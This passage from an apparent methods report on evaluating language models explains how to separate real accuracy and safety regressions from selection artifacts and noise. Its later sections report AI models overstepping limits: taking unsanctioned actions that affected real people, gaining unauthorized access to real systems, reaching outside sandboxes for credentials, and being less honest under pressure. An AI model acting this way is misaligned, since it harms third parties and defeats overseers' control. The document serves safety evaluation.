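1. For each question, draw a new set of answers at random from the ones each version gave, allowing the same answer to come up more than once.
2. Apply the flagging rule to these redrawn answers.
3. On the questions it flags, compare the loss in the redrawn answers with the loss in the full original data. The excess is due to selection.
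4. Repeat this thousands of times and subtract the average excess from the loss originally reported.

This method corrects the average loss on the list but does not identify which entries are false. It also needs more than one answer per question, because redrawing from a single answer always returns the same answer, which makes the correction zero. With four answers per question from each version, the redrawn data have on average only three quarters of the true noise variance. A question with four right answers out of four never varies in the redrawn data, although a model with a 90% pass rate on that question gets four out of four only about 66% of the time.

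The ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable when options are nearly tied, which is when selection distorts results most. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, address this by drawing fewer tasks than the test contains, such as 268 from a test of 500, and rescaling the result. In the smaller sample, noise outweighs small observed gaps between models, as it would if the models were truly tied.

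### Conditioning on the selection

Another approach adjusts the probabilities to account for only large results making the list. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed such a method in 2024 for estimating the value of the best-performing option in an experiment. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's, so its possible values follow a bell curve with the lower part cut off. The method estimates the true value as the one that would make the observed score the median of that truncated curve.

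For flagged examples, the cut-off is the flagging threshold. Suppose researchers flag every example whose quality score falls by at least 40 points, and each measured fall has a standard error of 20. The correction reduces an observed fall of 80 points to 79 and a fall of 50 to 29, and it turns a fall of 45 into an estimated gain of 6. A fall just past the threshold is about what noise and selection would produce, so it gives little information about the size of any real loss.

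The confidence intervals reflect this, and near a tie they can become infinitely long. Andrews and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid, which keeps the interval inside a wider range that is valid whichever option wins. Both versions assume that errors are roughly bell-shaped, which is a poor fit for three or four right-or-wrong answers. When Berman and colleagues tested yes-or-no outcomes, the hybrid intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

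### How well the corrections work

Berman and colleagues compared the methods in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. The best correction depended on the quantity being estimated and on the true difference between the options, which they measured as Cohen's d (the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes).

| True difference (d) | Least biased for the value of the chosen option | Least biased for the value of the truly best option |
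|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction |

The middle column is the relevant one because the aim is to estimate the true loss on the flagged questions. Cross-fitting is therefore a sensible default after a light update, when most differences are small, but correction matters less after a heavy update that makes the model much worse on many questions.

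Berman and colleagues recommend using the uncorrected results to choose between options, because splitting the data leaves less of it for the choice. By their formula, with 50 participants per option and a true difference of 0.5, someone using all the data would pick the worse option 0.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for someone using half. Developers can likewise use every available answer to decide which questions to repair first, as long as they measure the loss with separate answers.

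In their leaderboard study, Xu and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43.4% of the time, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points. The winner's score averaged 1.23 points above its true accuracy, and their bootstrap reduced this bias to 0.22 points. With a true gap of 10 points, the bias was almost zero but the bootstrap still subtracted 0.18 points, so a correction can overshoot.

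They then compared four corrections in simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models fix software bugs. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and random variation.

| Correction to the winner's score | Remaining bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
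| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Sample splitting removed nearly all the bias, but its corrections varied more from one simulation to the next. Empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the bias. This version assumed that the models' accuracies follow a single Beta distribution and ignored that the same tasks tend to be hard for all models. Shrinkage may still work for flagged examples, where a thousand questions provide plenty of data about how pass rates vary. But this result shows that it can leave most of the bias in place when its assumptions about that variation fit badly.

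The percentages from this study don't apply to lists of negative flips. Xu and colleagues kept each model's recorded answers and asked how the ranking would change with other tasks. They note that variation from regenerating answers needs a separate assessment. That variation is the concern for a flagged example, where the question stays the same and the answers change.

The same limit applies to SIREN, a protocol that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes for prompts and programs tuned on a benchmark. SIREN freezes the shortlist once the search is over, then repeatedly selects a winner on one part of the benchmark and scores it on the rest. Experiments on MMLU-Pro in the paper show that reporting the winner's original score can be too optimistic and can change which system a developer would deploy. SIREN estimates how well the whole procedure of tuning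 and selecting would do on new questions, not the loss on any one question. Freezing the list before measuring it is equally good practice for negative flips.

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) applied cross-fitting to the choice of prompts. They did 12 runs of prompt-search programs, using the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to detect toxic comments in six languages. They then checked whether each run had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned, scoring each prompt by its accuracy in its worst language. In the run with the largest gap, the best discarded prompt appeared to score 0.068 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Cross-fitting reduced this gap to 0.047, which was compatible with chance (p = 0.15).

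The average over all 12 runs is more informative, because nobody selected it for being large. It fell from 0.021 to −0.001, so the apparent advantage of the discarded prompts disappeared. Marchenko and Somov split the test comments between the two halves and ran the model at temperature zero, so this result, too, is about choosing among prompts and doesn't measure whether the model would repeat an answer.

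*BRIDGE* (2026) studies rules for accepting updates to clinical prediction models. It found that requiring a cautious lower estimate of the gain to be positive prevented more false improvements than cross-fitting did. A team flagging losses could similarly list a question only when a cautious lower estimate of its loss is above zero.

### Testing a single question

A verdict on one question takes many more answers than an average over a list. Suppose each version answers the question n times. If the pass rate hasn't changed, the right answers are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 2n attempts. Given s right answers in total, the probability that exactly x of them came from the old version is

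C(n, x) × C(n, s − x)/C(2n, s),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and the test that uses it is Fisher's exact test. It needs no estimate of the pass rate and is valid for any number of answers.

Evidence of a loss is strongest when the old version is right every time and the new one is wrong every time. With three answers each, there are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to place three right answers among six attempts, and only one puts them all with the old version. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, and counting the equally extreme opposite result doubles it to 0.10.

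| Answers from each version | Possible arrangements | p-value of a complete reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

Three answers per version can therefore never establish a change on one question at the usual 5% level. Ten answers can, but only if the drop is large. A drop from nine right answers to three gives p = 0.02, while a drop from eight to four gives p = 0.17. A drop from seven to four, which counts as a reliable decline under Cacioli's Reliable Change Index, gives p = 0.37.

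Smaller losses take far more answers to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a fall at the 5% level requires roughly 7.8 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/(p − q)² answers from each version, where p and q are the old and new pass rates. That is about 17 answers per version for a fall from 90% to 50%, 90 for a fall from 70% to 50%, and 380 for a fall from 60% to 50%. The exact test needs a few more.

Three answers can also seem sufficient when judged by reliability across the benchmark. Cacioli's reliability for a single answer (r) was 0.780 for Llama 3 8B and 0.735 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Spearman–Brown formula, 3r/(1 + 2r), gives reliabilities of 0.91 and 0.89 for the average of three answers.

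That figure describes how well the scores separate easy questions from hard ones for one model. On a question with a 50% pass rate, the average of three answers still has a standard error of 29 points. Changes are also less reliable than scores. If real changes between the two Llama versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, three answers from each would measure them with a reliability of only about 0.51.

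The exact test assumes independent answers, so it doesn't work with greedy decoding, cached copies or reused random seeds. It must also leave out the answers that led to the question being flagged. Suppose a question's pass rate is 50% both before and after post-training. With four answers from each model, the chance of a complete loss, where all four earlier answers pass and all four later ones fail, is 1 in 256. If the question was flagged because of the first pair of answers, and that pair is still counted, the chance is 1 in 64.

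### Testing 1,000 questions

Even a valid test produces false alarms when researchers apply it to every question on a benchmark. At the 5% level, 1,000 unchanged questions could produce as many as 50. The Holm correction would limit the chance of any false alarms to 5%, but the smallest p-value would then have to be below 0.00005. Even a complete reversal would need at least nine answers from each version to meet that threshold.

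Most teams can tolerate a few false entries if they know roughly how many to expect. False discovery control limits the expected false share of the final list. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which at a 5% limit works as follows for 1,000 questions:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/1,000, the next with 0.05 × 2/1,000, and so on.
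3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and report that question and all those before it.

The threshold loosens as the number of real losses grows. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

In the example with 30 ruined questions, each version could answer all 1,000 questions ten times. Researchers looking only for losses can use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value of a fall, as long as they decide this in advance. A fall of at least eight correct answers out of ten has a one-sided p-value of 0.00055 or less. About 28 of the ruined questions would fall this far, and the threshold for 28 discoveries is 0.0014, so the procedure would report all 28. The chance of even one false entry would be only about 4%. The method is stricter than its 5% limit here because ten answers allow only a few possible p-values.

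### Screening first and confirming later

Collecting ten answers from each version on 1,000 questions requires 20,000 in total, most of them on questions that show no sign of backsliding. A two-stage plan needs far fewer. Researchers screen all the questions with one answer from each version, then collect ten new answers from each on the flagged questions and apply the exact test only to the new answers.

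| Plan | Screening answers | Questions flagged | Confirming answers | Total answers | Ruined questions found, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers on every question | none | none | none | 20,000 | about 28 |
| Screen with one answer each | 2,000 | 114 | 2,280 | 4,280 | about 27 |
| Screen with two answers each | 4,000 | 160 | 3,200 | 7,200 | about 29 |

The screen with two answers flags any question on which the old version got more right than the new one. Both two-stage plans would produce fewer than one false entry on average. They do so well with few answers because the second stage tests only 114 or 160 questions, so the threshold for each question is more lenient. In the plan that uses the fewest answers, a question meets the threshold if the new version gets seven fewer answers right out of ten, and usually if it gets six fewer.

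However, the second stage can't detect a loss that the screen missed. The screen that uses the fewest answers misses about three of the 30 ruined questions, and it misses many more when the damage is partial.

| Fall in pass rate | Caught by one answer each | Caught by two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 5% | 90% | 99% |
| 95% to 50% | 48% | 70% |
| 60% to 40% | 36% | 48% |

Suppose the update also lowered accuracy on another 30 easy questions from 95% to 50%. The smallest screen would flag about 14 of them, and the second stage would confirm only about four. A short list of confirmed losses can therefore leave out many real ones.

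The confirmed losses also look too large. Those four questions would show an average fall of about 66 points on the confirming answers, although the true fall on each was 45, because only the most extreme results passed the test. To report the size of the loss on confirmed questions, researchers need a third set of answers or one of the corrections above. The average over all the flagged questions does not have this problem, since the confirming answers were not used to choose them.

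Researchers can check for losses that the screen missed by retesting a random sample of the unflagged questions. In the original example, collecting ten answers from each version on 100 of the 886 unflagged questions would require another 2,000 answers. The estimated average loss would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, equivalent to 12 right answers across all 886. That is precise enough to detect widespread damage, but not the three ruined questions that the screen missed.

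## Whether flagged safety regressions are real

To find safety regressions, researchers send harmful requests to a model before and after an update, then flag the requests that the old version refused and the new one answered. Refusals vary between attempts, just as right answers do on accuracy tests, so some of these flags are selection artifacts. But a team may need to act on a harmful answer even if the update didn't cause it, so it can't simply discard the false regressions.

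### How often refusals change without an update

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests were direct, with no tricks for getting around a refusal. Each model answered every request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance (limited help with warnings) or full compliance.

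Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. A before-and-after comparison would show far fewer label changes, because it compares only two answers per request, one from each version, and normally keeps the temperature fixed.

We can use Larsen's results at each temperature to make an estimate for that simpler comparison. When five answers to a request split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Averaging the share of pairs that disagree over all requests gives the chance that two answers from the same model to the same request get different labels. In half of those cases, the second answer will have the less safe label.

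| Model | Label varied in five greedy answers | Label varied in five answers at temperature 1 | Newly unsafe by chance, greedy | Newly unsafe by chance, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 2.3% | 5.7% |

The last two columns may be slightly too low, because some requests may have received all three labels. At temperature 1, an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B would appear to have become less safe on about 53 of the 876 requests, and safer on about as many. Under greedy decoding, it would appear less safe on about 11.

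Many of these changes are between a refusal and a partial answer. Across the four models, labels varied for an average of 24.9% of requests. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as unsafe and to 11.4% when he counted them as safe. If partial answers count as safe, comparing two answers picked at random from the 20 would make between 1.4% and 2.0% of requests look newly unsafe.

Stability also varies by type of request. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A list of apparent safety losses could therefore consist largely of requests for song lyrics and book passages.

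Unstable refusals also don't measure how dangerous a model is. Qwen3 8B had the largest share of requests with varying labels, yet it refused most often, in 92.5% of its answers. Gemma 3 12B had the smallest share and refused least often.

### What one answer can establish

Larsen also checked how often the label of a single Llama 3.1 8B answer matched the most common label among the model's answers to the same request, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. They matched 92.5% of the time when all 20 answers were counted. When only the five answers at one temperature were counted, they matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the single answer is itself counted when finding the most common label.

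The majority label is also a poor standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 16 times and complies four times, the majority label is a refusal, so a single refusal counts as correct. But anyone who repeats the request a few times will probably get the harmful answer. Larsen recommends at least three answers per request for 95% agreement with the majority, but if a model complies 5% of the time, all three answers would be refusals 86% of the time.

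### Judges that disagree

Some label changes come from the judge rather than the model being tested. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently on different occasions. For 154 requests, Qwen2.5 gave five identical answers under greedy decoding, but Haiku gave mixed labels on nine of them. The judge alone therefore caused the variation in at least nine of the 81 Qwen2.5 requests whose labels varied under greedy decoding.

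The true number could be much higher. Across all temperatures, Haiku gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen2.5 answers. It gave different labels to about 4.6% of pairs of greedy Qwen2.5 answers, identical or not. If Haiku was as inconsistent on the rest of the answers, it caused most of the apparent variation. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave different labels to only 0.4% of identical pairs, so one estimate of judge noise doesn't fit every model.

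Two different judges can disagree more systematically. Llama 3.1 70B and Haiku labelled the same roughly 35,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5, and they agreed on 89.1%. But both called most answers refusals, so random labels in the same proportions would have agreed 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

Sampling noise adds equally to apparent gains and losses, but the disagreements between these judges lean in one direction. Haiku chose a less safe label than Llama 3.1 70B on 8.8% of the answers and a safer one on 2.1%. If a team judged the old version with Llama and the new one with Haiku, refusals would appear to fall from 87% to 80% even if every answer stayed the same. Collecting more answers would measure this false drop more precisely but wouldn't remove it. The same judge needs to label both versions, so the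 old answers need new labels whenever the judge changes.

When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with varying labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This difference doesn't isolate judge error, because judges disagree most about borderline answers, and a model whose behavior really varies may produce more of those.

### Relapse after harmless training

A safety fix can appear to wear off when developers train the model further on ordinary data. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this for a different safety problem, models following misleading hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the hint. They applied four types of consistency training to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which match the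 model's written answers (BCT), its internal activations (ACT), its attention patterns (AttCT) or the rate at which it gives the hinted answer (RMCT).

They then trained every model, including the original models that had never received the fix, for another 125 steps on harmless instructions. Among the questions each model answered correctly without a hint, they measured how often a wrong hint led it to give the hinted answer.

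| Model | Followed wrong hints before | Followed wrong hints after | Rise | Rise beyond the original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 58.9% | 9.9 points | |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6% | 18.5% | 6.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1% | 33.0% | 8.9 points | −1.0 points |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7% | 36.3% | 10.6 points | +0.7 points |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1% | 19.9% | 10.8 points | +0.9 points |
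| Llama, original | 55.5% | 69.9% | 14.4 points | |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0% | 49.2% | 14.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6% | 43.4% | 19.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4% | 42.7% | 15.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2% | 19.2% | 15.0 points | +0.6 points |

After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the original model's own rise, no Gemma method's relapse differed from zero by more than the variation between random seeds. Before the subtraction, these methods appeared to lose between 19% and 45% of their improvement, so without the two original models, the table would look like clear evidence that the fixes are fragile. On Llama, ACT still showed some extra relapse in all three seeds after the subtraction, but its confidence interval included zero.

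This is a missing-control problem, not regression to the mean. The rises are averages over a whole set of questions, not just those picked for getting worse, so fresh answers wouldn't make them disappear. Gemma with BCT did follow more wrong hints after the extra training. But this doesn't show that the training undid the fix, because the same training had a similar effect on a model without it. To check whether the fix was undone, researchers need to give the unfixed model the same training rather than run the fixed model again.

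The subtraction was not part of the planned analysis, and its result depends on the scale. Llama's failure rate with RMCT rose by about as many points as the original model's, but it more than quadrupled, while the original's grew by about a quarter. On the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to changes in low rates, the rate with RMCT rose 2.2 times as much as the original's on Gemma and 2.8 times as much on Llama. A developer who cares about the relative increase in failures could reasonably call that a relapse.

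A clearer relapse also appeared on five kinds of hint that the consistency training had not included. Gemma with ACT or AttCT lost more than its entire improvement on these hints. After subtracting the original model's rise, the losses were still 42% and 50% of the improvement.

### Real damage from fine-tuning

The increases in hint-following among the original models are evidence that harmless training can weaken good behavior. Llama's rate of following the five other kinds of hint rose from 42.8% to 60.5%, and this change did not come from selecting bad examples. Each original model had only one training run, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but the rate for the trained hint rose in all ten models.

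Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when users don't intend it to, which led Gupta and colleagues to run their relapse test. Harmful training data can also compromise safety, and Kaplan's 12-point loss after training on bad medical advice persisted on newly written questions. Apparent safety losses therefore shouldn't be presumed to be noise.

### A hazard doesn't need a comparison

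Suppose an old model refuses a request in all 20 attempts, while the new one refuses 19 times and gives dangerous instructions once. If both have the same compliance rate, the harmful answer was equally likely to come from either, so the result is not evidence of a regression. The selection artifact weakens the claim that training made the model worse, but the harmful answer is still conclusive evidence of a hazard, because it shows that the new model can give those instructions.

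If the true rate of harmful answers is 5%, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one. Larsen found full compliance at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. Among those 454, the median expected number of attempts to get a harmful answer was two.

Selection can still inflate the estimated size of a hazard. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, it has an 18% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts, and the measured rate will then be at least 5%. Sampling new answers to the flagged requests corrects this estimate, as it does for accuracy.

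A team shouldn't dismiss a hazard because it doesn't recur in one or two retests. A model that complies with a harmful request 5% of the time will refuse a single retest 95% of the time. The team needs 59 refusals in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the compliance rate is below 5%. Researchers must set aside the answers that led to the flag when they estimate the size of a regression, but those answers are still evidence that the hazard exists.

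The main exception is an error by the judge. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 940 answers as refusals that Haiku had labeled as full compliance, so at least one of the judges was wrong about each. With 17,520 answers per model, a judge that mislabels one in a thousand could create about 17 false hazards. Someone who understands the subject should therefore read any answer serious enough to affect a release.

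Some hazards have been evident without comparing a model to an earlier one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The 95% interval for this rate is about 11% to 35%, and even the lower end would be alarming regardless of how an earlier model had behaved.

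Other hazards are too rare for a useful comparison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

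Even if all four of those incidents had come from the newer of two equally used models, the two-sided p-value would be 0.125, so four incidents can't establish at the usual 5% level that an update raised the rate. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a useful risk estimate either, because most of those models had no chance to cause the same kind of harm.

Developers report both hazards and regressions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read outside files, which is a hazard, and that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, which is a regression. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model did worse than Opus 5 in conversations about surveillance and influence operations but better in those about biological weapons. Its election integrity results were slightly lower but within the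 margin of error, so a small loss is still possible, and its possible size depends on the width of the margin.

### Telling 3.1% from 3.3%

Detecting a small difference between low failure rates takes many trials. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an AI system can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

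*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what is probably the same test. Siren gives a model a routine task and places something helpful just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once there, they misbehaved far less often than earlier models. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether failure means reaching outside the sandbox or misbehaving there, and comparisons between models must use the same definition.

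The earlier formula for detecting a change in a pass rate also works for failure rates. For failure rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the variances add up to 0.062 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires 7.8 × 0.062/0.000004, or about 120,000 trials per model.

| Failure rates | Trials needed per model |
|---|---|
| 39% and 3.1% | about 20 |
| 6% and 3% | about 750 |
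| 4% and 3% | about 5,300 |
| 3.3% and 3.1% | about 120,000 |

(The first row uses an exact test, because the formula is inaccurate for so few trials.)

The improvement since Mythos 5 would be obvious in almost any test, but the 0.2-point gap between the newer models would be much harder to detect. With 1,000 trials per model, the 95% interval for that gap would run from 1.7 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 1.3 points in favour of Opus 5.5. Such a result would not show that either model was safer, or that they were equally safe.

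Repeating a few hundred scenarios until they add up to 120,000 trials would give a precise result for those scenarios, but other scenarios might favor the other model. Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. More trials of the same test wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

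In most cases, it is more useful for a developer to rule out an increase large enough to matter than to detect a difference of 0.2 points. If both models have a true failure rate of 3.2%, about 3,800 trials per model give an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of one point or more, with a 5% error rate. Ruling out an increase of half a point takes about 15,300 trials per model.

### What a release decision should require

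A developer should set two limits before testing, one on how often the new model may fail and one on how much worse it may be than the old model. Both are needed because a new model could be no worse than its predecessor and still be dangerous, or could stay within the failure limit after losing much of its predecessor's safety without anyone noticing.

A model meets the limit on failures only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its failure rate is below the acceptable rate. If no failures occur in n independent trials, that upper end is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. For the most severe harms, one confirmed harmful answer should be enough to require a fix or an added safeguard, even without proof that the update caused it.

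To compare the new model with the old one, researchers should have both answer the same requests several times, under the same conditions and with the same judge. The upper end of the interval for the increase in failures should be below the limit. Finding no statistically significant increase isn't enough, because a small test will rarely detect one. Researchers should report every category they chose in advance, not only the worst one.

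The tests also need to match the system that people will use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. A model can therefore be acceptable for the public in one form and only for approved organizations in another. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment, such as telling the model about the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A developer can count such a safeguard only if it was active in the test and will be active after release.

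The choice of remedy depends partly on whether a hazard is also a regression. If the old model fails just as often when both models generate fresh answers, going back to it won't protect anyone, and both versions need the safeguard. If the new model is clearly worse, the developer can keep the old one in service while looking for the cause in the training, then test any repaired version alongside the unrepaired one. Even if two models fail equally often, the more capable one may be more dangerous because it can do more harm each time it fails.
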